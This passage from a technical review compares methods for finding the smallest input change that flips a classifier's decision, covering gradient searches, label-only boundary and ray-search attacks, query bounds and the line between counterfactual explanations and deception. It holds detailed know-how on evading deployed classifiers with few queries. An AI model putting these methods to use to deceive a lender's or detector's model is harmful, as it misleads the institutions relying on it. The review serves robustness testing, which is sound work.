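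Newer methods try to learn more from each query. *ACE* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation to choose each input based on the model's earlier answers. It reports needing far fewer model evaluations than earlier methods in tests on data with 21 to 784 features. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) also only queries the decision model, but looks for a varied set of alternatives. That suits a rejected applicant who wants options, but is less useful for measuring the minimal distance, which depends only on the closest alternative. Another family of label-only attacks saves queries by following the decision boundary.

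### Using the gradient to jump to the boundary

An owner who has the model's parameters can search much faster, even without being able to interpret them. DASH, Pal and colleagues' method, requires the gradients of a ReLU network. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that within each small region of inputs its score follows a linear formula like the loan model's, and the formula changes from one region to the next.

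The search begins at the original input and runs for up to ten rounds. Between rounds it keeps up to 16 promising inputs that have not yet changed the decision. Each round uses three kinds of move.

DASH first changes one feature at a time. It uses the network's weights to calculate the most that the score could change per unit of each feature, then divides the score change needed to flip the decision by this number to get the shortest step that could work. It tries that step, multiples of it up to 32, and both ends of the feature's permitted range. It switches a categorical feature directly from one permitted value to another, so it never tries fractional categories.

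Next, DASH computes gradients at up to 16 of the most promising inputs and treats the network as linear around each one. It can then calculate the distance to the boundary from the weights and the score still needed to change the decision. In the loan model, this would take DASH directly from (0, 0) to the true minimum at (0.12, −0.16). Because the linear formula may change along the way in a real network, DASH tries steps from one-eighth to 32 times the calculated length, and also tries changing only the features with the largest gradients.

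The last kind of move uses the same gradients but starts again from the original input. If the search finds a good direction after several rounds, a straight line from the original in that direction may reach the boundary sooner than the winding path the search took. When Pal and colleagues removed these moves in a test on 900 cases, the share of answers within 5% of the best known distance fell from 95.6% to 90.1%.

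DASH evaluates the new inputs in batches, which saves a lot of time. Whenever an allowed input changes the decision and is closer than the best so far, it becomes the new best. DASH ranks the others by the distance they have covered plus an estimate of the distance remaining. For example, an input that has gained half the missing score over a distance of 0.1 gets an estimated total of 0.2. At the end, DASH repeatedly halves the gap between the best input and the boundary, moving only the numerical features, and checks the result before accepting it.

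Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine earlier heuristics on two sets of credit data (HELOC and Give Me Some Credit), the Adult census data, and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They trained 60 networks, took 50 inputs for each and used three distance measures, which gave 9,000 cases. An answer had to obey the rules on what could change, and a failed search counted against the method. The table shows results for DASH and four of the earlier heuristics. The last column shows how far, at most, each method's result was from the best known distance in nine cases out of ten.

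| Method | How it searches | Valid answers | Within 5% of best found | Nine in ten cases within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | as above | 99.4% | 94.6% | 1.02 × best |
| PGD-bisect | follows gradients inside a radius, then adjusts the radius | 93.6% | 41.1% | 43 × best |
| Wachter and colleagues | penalty objective | 93.0% | 37.5% | 19 × best |
| NICE | copies values from the nearest training row with the desired class | 98.9% | 14.6% | 6 × best |
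| Growing Spheres | samples at random, farther and farther out | 74.1% | 8.0% | too many failures |

DASH took a median of 0.061 seconds per case, against 0.298 for PGD-bisect and 1.583 for the penalty objective.

"Best found" means the smallest valid distance that any of the ten methods, including DASH, returned. A high share therefore shows that DASH beats the other methods, but not that it finds the true minimum. Better evidence on whether it does comes from 3,448 cases in which an exact solver, a program that can prove no closer answer exists, finished in time. DASH came within 1% of the proven minimum in 82.7% of them. These cases are probably easier than average, since the solver ran only on the shallower networks and often ran out of time even there.

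The rivals were also at some disadvantage, because Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of all nine and gave FAB, a strong image attack, no information about which features could change. Only 33.1% of FAB's answers were valid, but nearly all the valid ones were within 5% of the best. On handwritten digits, where every pixel may change, FAB came within 5% of the best in at least 97% of cases under each distance measure, while DASH did so in only 45% to 61%. On gene-activity data, PGD-bisect beat DASH under two of the three measures. DASH's advantage seems to come largely from handling categories and rules well, so it is a good choice for loan forms but a poor one for photographs.

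CERTIFAI was not among the nine methods, so these results don't show how far its answers are from the minimum. Growing Spheres is the most similar of the nine, because it also samples at random and needs only the model's decisions. Its poor results suggest that random search can end up far from the minimum, but they may not apply to CERTIFAI, because Growing Spheres doesn't breed its candidates as CERTIFAI does.

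### Every distance found is an upper bound

Suppose a search returns an allowed input c that changes the decision. The nearest such input can't be farther away than c, because c is itself one of the candidates. So

true minimal distance ≤ d(x, c)

whatever the method and however badly it searched. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states the same inequality for attacks that use gradients. An error in the search can only make the distance too large. It never makes the model look easier to fool than it is, provided that c obeys the rules of the threat model.

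Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that CERTIFAI may miss the nearest input, and argue that the same is true of any practical method for arbitrary models. CognitiveScale, the company that turned the method into a product, guarantees in its *Certifai Algorithm Primer* that the model gives a different answer for the counterfactual, but not that the counterfactual is the nearest one.

The size of the error depends on the search. After one generation, CERTIFAI put the loan applicant 0.28 from the boundary, 41% too far. Google's What-If tool, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, accepts only real data points as counterfactuals. If the nearest approved applicant on file were at (0.5, −0.5), the tool would give a distance of 0.71, more than three times the true distance. A tester who allows changes of up to 0.25 would conclude from either result that this applicant can't cheat, though a change of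 0.2 is enough.

Search error can also make models rank in the wrong order. Suppose a second bank's model has its boundary 0.25 from the same applicant, and the search finds that distance exactly. The tester would see 0.28 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, and would recommend the first, even though it is easier to fool. CERScore, the average counterfactual distance that Sharma and colleagues use to rank models, can misrank them in the same way.

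Pal and colleagues found that a weak search can overestimate distances by different factors on different data, which can change how networks rank for robustness. When they measured distance by the sum of changes, PGD-bisect came within 5% of the proven minimum in all 187 solved cases on the census data. On the reoffending data it did so in only 2.6% of 313 cases, and its typical answer was about 1.5 times the minimum distance. A tester who relied on PGD-bisect would overestimate the robustness of the reoffending networks by about 50% but get the census networks right.

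The error can also vary between people assessed by the same model. Khouna (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, warns that heuristic searches may give some users relevant advice but suggest changes to others that are larger than necessary. In a robustness test, the inputs with the largest measured distances may therefore be the ones on which the search did worst.

When a search finds nothing, the tester has no upper bound for that input. A tester who leaves it out of the average assumes that it resembles the rest, while one who counts it as safe assumes that no deception exists. The second assumption is sometimes correct, since the exact solver proved that no permitted change could alter the decision for four of the inputs in Pal and colleagues' tests. But Growing Spheres failed on about a quarter of all cases, and DASH could solve nearly all of those.

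If a search returns an invalid row or one that requires a forbidden change, its distance from the original gives no upper bound on how far an attacker must move. The nearest input the attacker could actually submit may be farther away. Growing Spheres changed the decision on every census case, but only 45.6% of its answers were valid rows with permitted changes.

A tester can run several different searches on each input and keep the smallest valid distance. This is still an upper bound on the true minimum distance, but it is at least as close as the result of any single search. The extra runs matter most for models that look robust, because a large distance may mean that the boundary is far away or that the searches missed its nearest point.

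## Finding the boundary when the model returns only a label

CERTIFAI's genetic search can take 30 million queries per image, partly because the label provides no information until the decision changes. Other label-only attacks first find the decision boundary and then search close to it. Current ones often succeed on images within a few thousand queries, and sometimes within fifty.

### Bisecting towards the original

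Suppose the tester knows that the bank denies (0, 0) and approves (1, 0). The decision changes somewhere on the line between them. The tester queries the midpoint, (0.5, 0), and the bank approves it, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The bank denies (0.25, 0), so the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the gap. After ten queries the gap is 1/1024, which places the boundary on this line 0.333 from (0, 0), to within 0.001.

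Bisection must start from an input that already gets the wanted decision, which for a loan could be any approved application. On a neural network, the line between the two inputs may cross the boundary several times, and bisection then finds only one of the crossings. Even in the loan model, 0.333 is well above the true minimal distance of 0.2, because the tester has searched only along the income axis. To find a closer point, the tester has to move along the boundary.

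### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a random walk that they called the Boundary Attack:

1. Start from an input that already has the wanted decision. Random noise will do if any wrong class counts, and an image of the chosen class if only one does.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and query the model.
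3. If the decision holds, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new input if the decision still holds. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust the lengths of both steps and repeat, until the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

The attack adjusts its step length according to how many random sideways steps stay on the wanted side of the boundary. Near a flat boundary, about half do. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps. If half or more do, it lengthens them.

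Brendel and colleagues compared the results with three attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, the typical change was about 2% shorter, in Euclidean length, than that of the best gradient attack. On three networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), it was 12% to 24% longer. A search that uses only labels can therefore find changes nearly as small as those found with gradients, if the tester can make enough queries. The random walk uses many queries because the steps it rejects provide almost no information.

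*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, an attack that makes better use of each label the model returns. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on opaque models, the attack adds random noise to the original input until the label changes, then bisects back to the boundary. It then estimates which way the boundary faces, steps in that direction and bisects again.

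The attack makes the estimate from probes, which are queries a short distance from the boundary point in random directions. It adds up the directions that give the wanted decision and subtracts those that don't. The resulting direction points toward the wanted side, roughly at right angles to the boundary.

At (0.333, 0) in the loan model, suppose the four probes happen to be more income, less income, more debt and less debt. The bank approves the first and the last. Adding those two directions and subtracting the other two gives (2, −2), which scales to (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. The true perpendicular is (0.6, −0.8), so the estimate from four labels is off by about 8 degrees. The tester steps 0.333 in the estimated direction, checks that the bank approves, and bisects towards (0, 0). Each round takes about 15 queries.

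| After | Approved input | Distance | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bisection | (0.333, 0) | 0.333 | 10 |
| round 1 | (0.215, −0.089) | 0.232 | 25 |
| round 2 | (0.170, −0.123) | 0.210 | 40 |
| round 3 | (0.153, −0.135) | 0.204 | 55 |

If the tester reused the same four probes in every round, the search would settle at (0.143, −0.143), a distance of 0.202. With fresh random probes in each round, the errors cancel out and the search follows the boundary to (0.12, −0.16), a distance of 0.2.

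Images have many more directions to get wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how good such an estimate is. With q random probes at right angles to one another in d dimensions,

expected squared cosine = (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d

where the cosine is 1 if the estimate points exactly the right way and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, 200 probes give a typical cosine of about 0.2. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels they give about 0.02, so each round makes only a little progress.

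### Searching over directions

Ray search starts from the original input instead. The tester picks a direction θ and measures g(θ), the distance to the boundary in that direction, then searches for the direction with the smallest g. For the applicant at (0, 0), g is 0.333 for raising income alone, 0.25 for cutting debt alone and 0.2 for the direction (0.6, −0.8). Raising debt alone never leads to approval, so g is infinite in that direction.

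Xu and colleagues use one query to test whether a new direction improves on the current best. Suppose the shortest distance to the boundary found so far is 0.333. The tester moves 0.333 along a new direction, (0.8, −0.6), and the bank approves. The boundary must be nearer than that along this line, so the segment is worth bisecting. If the tester instead tries (0.8, 0.6), the bank denies, and the tester drops that direction after one query.

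*RayS* (Chen, 2020) applies ray search to attackers who can change each feature only up to a fixed limit. Such an attacker usually does best by moving every feature by the full amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all pluses. It flips the signs in one half of the list, then the other, and keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. Then it does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. In the loan model, raising both income and debt never leads to approval, and neither does flipping the sign for income. Flipping the sign for debt gives (+, −), which reaches the boundary at 0.143, the true minimum when distance is measured by the largest change to any feature.

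Flipping whole blocks works on images because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. The columns of a loan form are in no particular order, so the blocks probably help less there.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested RayS and HopSkipJump on ImageNet with 5,000 queries per image and changes of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. RayS changed the network's decision on 93.4% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.2%. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 0.01, the rates were 54.1% for RayS and 39.7% for HopSkipJump. A label-only search can also find deceptions that a gradient attack misses. On some defended networks, Chen found robust accuracy as much as 28% lower with RayS than with PGD, the most popular gradient attack.

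In December 2025, Xu and colleagues published ARS-OPT, a ray search for Euclidean distance. Earlier methods adjusted the direction using only the latest estimate. ARS-OPT also uses its past moves. It blends a running record of them with the current direction to predict where the search is heading, and makes its next estimate there.

ARS-OPT's memory helped on one of the two ImageNet networks but not on the other. After 10,000 queries against Swin, a transformer, its average distance was 7.21, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT, an older ray search without the memory. Against Inception-v4 it was 9.30, and Sign-OPT did slightly better with 8.79. Restricting the probes to coarse patterns of 56 × 56 pixels made much more difference, reducing ARS-OPT's distance to 3.99 on Swin and 3.92 on Inception-v4. A distance of 3.92 corresponds to changing every value in the image by about 2/255. QEBA, an older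 attack with a similar restriction, reached 3.66 on Inception-v4. The improvement seems to come mainly from having fewer directions to search.

### What scores add and how surrogates save queries

With scores, the tester can recover the loan model's weights in three queries and calculate the smallest change, (0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. The label-only search used 55 queries and had still only reached a length of 0.204. Scores change with the input everywhere, so the tester can start measuring at the original input without first finding the boundary. Scores also show how much a change helps. A tester with only labels learns at most whether it helps, and needs a whole bisection to get an exact value of g in ray search.

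Once the search is at the boundary, though, labels work surprisingly well. If the tester could measure the exact slope along each of the q probes, the expected squared cosine would be q/d. The formula for labels gives about 64% of that when q is 200. Most of the extra queries that labels require are probably spent reaching the boundary and returning to it after every step.

A tester who sees only labels can partly compensate for the missing information by using a surrogate, a copy of the target model. The simplest method is to find an input that deceives the copy and send it to the target, which takes one query. This fails when the target classifies that input differently from the copy. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest changes to an input are the least likely to deceive the target too.

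It is safer to take a direction from the surrogate and check it with the target's labels. Suppose a tester trains a surrogate loan model on another bank's records and gets weights of 2 and −3. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is (0.55, −0.83). Bisecting along that direction on the real model takes ten queries and finds the boundary at a distance of 0.2003, closer than the point found with 55 queries and no surrogate.

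PARS-OPT, the second attack by Xu and colleagues, adds the surrogates' gradients to the random probes and measures how much each one helps on the target. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and counted an attack as successful when the root-mean-square change to the image's values was below about 0.032. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT had succeeded on 30.7% of images and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT got about as close to the original image in 2,000 queries as ARS-OPT did in nearly 10,000.

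How much a surrogate helps depends on how similar it is to the target. Against Swin, a surrogate with an older, convolutional design cut the average distance at 2,000 queries from 41.91 to 29.26. Adding a second surrogate, one with transformer components, cut it to 12.73. The benefit can also shrink as the number of queries grows. When the attack had to make Inception-v4 return a chosen class, two surrogates reduced the distance from 65.53 to 43.91 after 2,000 queries, but only from 12.69 to 12.32 after 20,000.

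The attacker also has to obtain the surrogate. Many ready-made networks exist for photographs, but someone attacking a bank's classifier would have to train one on similar records or on labels the classifier returns. If the attacker uses those labels, getting them adds to the query total.

### Starting closer to the boundary

Two attacks from 2026 save queries without a surrogate by choosing a better first direction. In January, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented DPAttack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, for attackers who will accept any wrong class. DPAttack measures how strongly the original image varies at each spatial frequency and generates noise with the same profile, which requires no queries. On a standard ImageNet network, the average distance to the boundary in this direction, measured by the largest change to any pixel value, was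 0.078, compared with 0.363 for plain random noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction, in which every sign is positive. DPAttack then flips signs in blocks that follow the pattern of the noise, whereas RayS divides the image into equal parts.

With changes of at most 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of 200 images within 50 queries, compared with 16.5% for RayS and 6% for HopSkipJump. By 1,000 queries, DPAttack had reached 97.5% and RayS 89.5%, so the better start matters most when an attacker can make only a few queries.

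Reaching one chosen class is much harder than reaching any wrong class. On ImageNet, RayS found no direction leading to the chosen class, even with 10,000 queries per image. GuidedRay, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from an example image of that class. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the example, records whether each pixel of the result is brighter or darker than in the original, and uses those signs as a direction. It tests each direction with one query and switches to RayS once a direction reaches the class.

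GuidedRay's success rate within 5,000 queries was 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both with changes of at most 0.03. On ImageNet it was 40.2% with a limit of 0.2, a fifth of the full brightness range, which an observer might well notice. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the success rate fell to 5.7%.

One supporting figure is hard to accept as it stands. Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of directions taken from example images on ImageNet pass the one-query check. But when they scanned 200 points along such directions, only 10.1% reached the chosen class. Checking one point shouldn't find the class more often than checking 200, unless the two tests differed in some other way.

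The ImageNet results side by side:

| Attack | Wanted decision | Largest allowed change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | any wrong class | 0.03 | 5,000 | 19.2% |
| RayS | any wrong class | 0.03 | 5,000 | 93.4% |
| DPAttack | any wrong class | 0.05 | 100 | 66.0% |
| DPAttack | any wrong class | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| GuidedRay, 1 example image | chosen class | 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |
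| GuidedRay, 30 example images | chosen class | 0.2 | 5,000 | 77.4% |
| ARS-OPT | any wrong class | 0.032 (root mean square) | 10,000 | 30.7% |
| PARS-OPT, 2 surrogates | any wrong class | 0.032 (root mean square) | 10,000 | 78.8% |

The networks and limits differ, so the table can't rank all the attacks, but it gives an idea of the effort involved. Against a system that allows 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 5,000 queries takes five days, while the genetic search could take decades. An attack that needs 100 queries can finish on the first morning, unless the operator notices a stream of nearly identical inputs.

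### A tabular attack that reports 95% success

All these attacks move through the input space in small steps. This works for pixels but not for categorical features, since a loan form has no midpoint between "employed" and "self-employed". A tester can hold the categories fixed and bisect the numerical features, but then has to choose the categories some other way.

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, propose a label-only attack for tabular data. It ranks the features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It then changes influential features at random, more and more widely, until the decision changes, and uses bisection to move back to the boundary. Finally, it moves features one at a time towards their original values, as long as the new decision holds. They tested it on eight models and five datasets, including credit-card approvals,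 and report success rates of 95% to 100%.

Kazoom and colleagues report that the attack takes an average of about 3 to 10 iterations per row, but it needs more labels than that because the count leaves out SHAP's model calls. SHAP estimates a feature's influence by running the model on many versions of the row, usually hundreds or thousands, with some features replaced. A tester could do this with labels, counting "approve" as 1 and "deny" as 0, but each version takes a query, and the replacement values have to come from typical rows of data. When the attack aims for a chosen class, it also uses a set of rows from that class, such as training data.

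The distance is a bigger problem. Kazoom and colleagues measure the size of a change as

d(x, x′)² = Σ |SHAPⱼ| · (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

so a change to a feature with no SHAP value counts as no change at all. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average. The applicant at (0, 0) is average in both features, so both SHAP values are zero and every possible application is at distance zero.

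An applicant at (−1, 0), with low income and average debt, has SHAP values of −3 and 0. The attack picks features in proportion to their SHAP values, so it would only ever change this applicant's income, which has to rise by 1.33. Cutting debt by 1 would also be enough, but the attack would never make that change, even though its own formula gives it a distance of zero.

Kazoom and colleagues define a limit on the size of the change, but they report results for a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations, without giving distances. Without a tight limit, a high success rate is easy to get. For example, replacing a denied application with an approved one changes the bank's decision, and the Boundary Attack starts from such a replacement. On the credit data, the attacks averaged ten iterations, the maximum allowed, for seven of the eight models, so they were not stopping early after finding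 that a tiny change was enough.

Some of the models also performed poorly at their tasks. A language model without fine-tuning classified only 22.5% of positions correctly in the two-class tic-tac-toe task, so its 100% attack success rate is weak evidence about robustness. But the claim doesn't depend on such cases, since attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against models with about 80% accuracy on the credit data.

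The reported 95% is therefore good evidence that the search can find some row with a different decision, but it does little to show that a small change is enough. Simonetto and colleagues imposed a distance limit and gave their attack more information, and two of their botnet detectors still resisted it throughout. To compare the two results, a tester would have to rerun Kazoom's attack with a fixed limit in ordinary distance or cost and count the SHAP calls as queries.

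### How many queries evasion needs

Researchers have proved how many labels are enough to attack some simple classifiers. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) asks whether an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to attack it without knowing its parameters. The attacker starts with one input from each class and may query any other. To succeed, it must find an undetected input whose adversarial cost is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

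They proved this is possible for linear classifiers, to within any factor above 1, when the size of a deception is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to the features. The smallest deception then changes only the feature whose weight in the classifier is largest relative to its weight in that sum, as in the loan model.

If the tester assumes that the loan model's boundary is straight, two points are enough to find it. One bisection along the income axis finds the boundary at u = 1/3, and another along the debt axis finds it at v = −1/4, so the boundary is 3u − 4v = 1. This takes about 20 labels instead of the 55 needed to follow the boundary. With 102 features, the same method takes somewhat over 1,000 queries.

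Blaine Nelson and colleagues extended the result in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) to classifiers with one convex class. A class is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. According to *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), an earlier version of the work, these include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary, which is hard in general. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) says the number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of dimensions and the level of approximation.

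If the denied class is convex, a few queries can settle the decision for a whole region. Suppose the tester measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The inputs within distance c of the applicant then form a diamond with two corners per feature. If the bank denies every corner, it must also deny everything inside. Any corner it approves is a deception of size c.

For the applicant at (0, 0), the bank denies all four corners at c = 0.2 and approves (0, −0.3) at c = 0.3, so the minimal distance is between 0.2 and 0.3. Ten rounds of bisection on c narrow this range to a width of about 0.0001, using at most 2,040 queries even with 102 features. Unlike the searches described so far, this one gives a lower bound as well as an upper bound.

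Brendel and colleagues point out that neither result covers neural networks, because both depend on the shape of the classes. A network might deny every corner of the diamond and still approve applications in a small region near (0.05, −0.05). Checking the corners would miss that region, and bisection could miss it too if the line being searched passed to one side.

The newer attacks also have theorems, but these don't fill the gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining error of an idealised PARS-OPT shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps if g is smooth and convex, but a network's g may be neither. Liu and colleagues calculate how many random sign patterns would guarantee a reasonable match with the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of a cosine similarity of 0.1, if its unknown constant is 1.

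Real attacks succeed with far fewer queries because they don't pick patterns at random and because a partial match is often enough. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for the 20% to 30% of pixels with the largest gradients fools image networks more than 70% of the time. That explains why a few hundred labels can be enough to deceive a network, but not how many failed queries a tester would need before calling one safe.

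## Telling a deception from a justified change of decision

For the applicant at (0, 0), a good search returns an application just past (0.12, −0.16), the nearest point on the boundary. At €14,000 per standard deviation, that means €1,680 more income and slightly less debt. An applicant who reports these figures falsely deceives the bank, but if the figures are true, the bank is probably right to approve the application. The form is identical in both cases, so a tester can't tell from the search result alone whether it shows a deception or a justified change of decision.

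A tester who counts every changed decision as a weakness penalizes a model for responding to information that should affect its decisions. A loan model that ignored income could never be deceived about income, but it would be bad at predicting who can repay.

### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Most attacks on images change many pixels slightly, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few features. A counterfactual should also describe a possible world, in Lewis's sense, and an altered image often couldn't occur naturally.

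Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, and reject both proposed differences between them. Some attacks change a single pixel, which is usually enough to make an image network choose a wrong class, yet such a change explains nothing. Altered images can also belong to possible worlds, since attackers have printed them, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier.

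Browne and Swift distinguish a deception from a justified change of decision by what the changed features mean to people. An applicant can understand "You would have received the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000", but not a list of changed brightness values, although the same computation produces both. A counterfactual can explain a decision even when the feature it identifies is not a legitimate basis for that decision. If it shows that a hiring decision depended on race, it also gives a reason to reject the decision.

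Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ by definition, because the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but can be right or wrong about a counterfactual. He imagines a perfect image classifier, which correctly classifies every image that has a correct class. A search for the image nearest to a handwritten 3 that gets a different class might return a 9 that looks a lot like the 3. That 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier is right about it. So a model can have counterfactuals without adversarial examples.

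Suppose that loan applicants repay exactly when 3u − 4v − 1 is above zero. The bank's model is then perfect, yet the applicant at (0, 0) is only 0.2 from the boundary. A short minimal distance therefore does not prove that the model makes mistakes.

The argument assumes that an adversarial example involves an error by definition. Someone who uses the term for anything an attack returns could reject that assumption. Much of the dispute is about words, since Freiesleben agrees that both searches solve the same optimisation problem. But his usage is more helpful to a tester because it separates a model's mistakes from its correct answers.

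Freiesleben's example of a loan applicant who invents two pets shows why the meaning of the features isn't enough to tell a deception from a justified change of decision. A number of pets is as easy to understand as an income, so the change explains the approval. If pets have no bearing on repayment, it also exposes a mistake by the classifier. Ballet and colleagues, whom Freiesleben cites, similarly attack models of tabular data by asking experts which features seem irrelevant and then mainly changing those.

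A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that only a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with a different decision. Suppose an application gets a different decision but is slightly more distant because it also changes the applicant's gender from female to male, which the model ignores. As an explanation, it would wrongly suggest that gender mattered, but an attacker wouldn't care about the extra change.

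He also explains why searches on images mostly find mistakes. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. A nearby image that the model classifies differently is therefore probably unlike anything it was trained on. Tabular data usually has fewer features with simpler relations between them, and searches on it often change only a few features or stay close to real data. As a result, more of the changed decisions are correct.

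For this reason, Freiesleben thinks Sharma and colleagues' robustness measure, which uses the distance to counterfactuals, won't work for tabular data. That seems too strong where applicants can lie, because the distance still shows how much they would have to misstate. But it can't show how often the model is wrong.

### Attacks and explanations often find the same input

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compared methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. The three gradient-based methods, which are the penalty search by Wachter and colleagues and the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, can all reach the same point on a linear model.

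Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, let m be the missing score and let δ be the change to the input. The penalty search then minimises

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

Here λ is the weight on the distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues put it on the missed target. Moving at right angles to w makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the best change has the form δ = t·w. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

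δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

In the loan model, m is 1 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the change has length 5/(25 + λ), which approaches the minimal 0.2 only as λ goes to zero.

DeepFool moves straight to the boundary of a linear model, with a change of −f(x)·w/‖w‖², or (0.12, −0.16). The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, −2f(x + δ))

The second term pushes the input along w until the score reaches zero, and then the term becomes zero. If c is at least m/‖w‖², which is 0.04 here, the attack also ends at (0.12, −0.16).

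In a 2021 preprint of the paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a specific weight at which the methods were supposed to agree:

λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)

For the loan model this is 25/24, about 1.04. But the preprint's own formula for the change then gives a length of 0.192 and a score of −0.04, so the bank would still deny the application. The mistake comes from a missing factor of 1/λ in the proof. The published version drops this weight and lets λ go to zero instead. Both versions still describe raising λ until the score reaches the target, but when λ is the weight on the distance, as in this formula, a tester should lower it.

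Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper limits on how far apart the results can be for models that are only approximately linear near the input. These limits shrink as the original input gets closer to the boundary.

They then tested the methods on three datasets. Adult has census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the task is to decide whom to release on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network.

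The tests included a second family of methods, C-CHVAE for explanations and NAE for attacks. Both search within a compressed representation learned from the data, so that their results resemble real rows. For each input, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how each method changed them, then measured the correlation between an explanation's ranking and an attack's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

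| Data | Model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression | 0.90–0.95 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult | neural network | 0.92–0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.93–1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit | logistic regression | 0.92–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit | neural network | 0.97–0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

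An explanation method therefore agreed better with attacks that search the same way than with other attacks. Some of this agreement follows from the methods' design. C-CHVAE and NAE used the same learned representation, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that their objectives are then identical if every feature may change, as in these tests. On logistic regression, the gradient methods should in theory agree perfectly, but they fell slightly short, probably because of practical details such as an optimiser that scales each feature's step separately.

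Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who give people counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The correlations can't answer this question, because nobody checked whether the new decisions were right. An attack and an explanation can return the same input whether or not approving it is a mistake.

### Gaming and real improvement

Whether an approval is a mistake can depend on how the applicant came to have the new values. Researchers in strategic classification study people who change their features in response to a classifier. In a 2016 model by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, the bank announces its rule and applicants then change their features if doing so is worth it to them. Their true class stays the same, so every change in this model is gaming. In 2020 John Miller and colleagues distinguished gaming from improvement, which also changes the outcome the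 classifier is meant to predict. They argued that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect.

Suppose the bank's records show that pet owners repay more often, perhaps because many of them own their homes. The bank retrains its model, which now adds 0.6 points per pet. The applicant at (0, 0) has no pets and needs just over one point, so two pets are enough. Four ways of getting approved then look like this:

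| What the applicant does | Is the form true? | Does repayment become more likely? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| earns more | yes | yes | improvement |
| forges a payslip | no | no | gaming |
| invents two pets | no | no | gaming |
| adopts two dogs | yes | no | gaming, without a lie |

The forged payslip may not reveal any fault in the model. If people who really have that income usually repay, the model classified the application correctly as written, and the bank's mistake was to believe it. Freiesleben's formal definition of an adversarial example compares the model's output with the true class of the altered input, so this deception doesn't qualify, and a tester who counted only the model's errors would miss it.

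The model's reliance on pets is a problem because checking for them would stop an applicant who invents pets but not one who adopts two dogs to get approved. A long-standing owner with the same form may still be a good risk, because that person is more likely to own a home. Pets predict repayment only if applicants don't get them to gain approval, so the tester has to judge the change as well as the final values.

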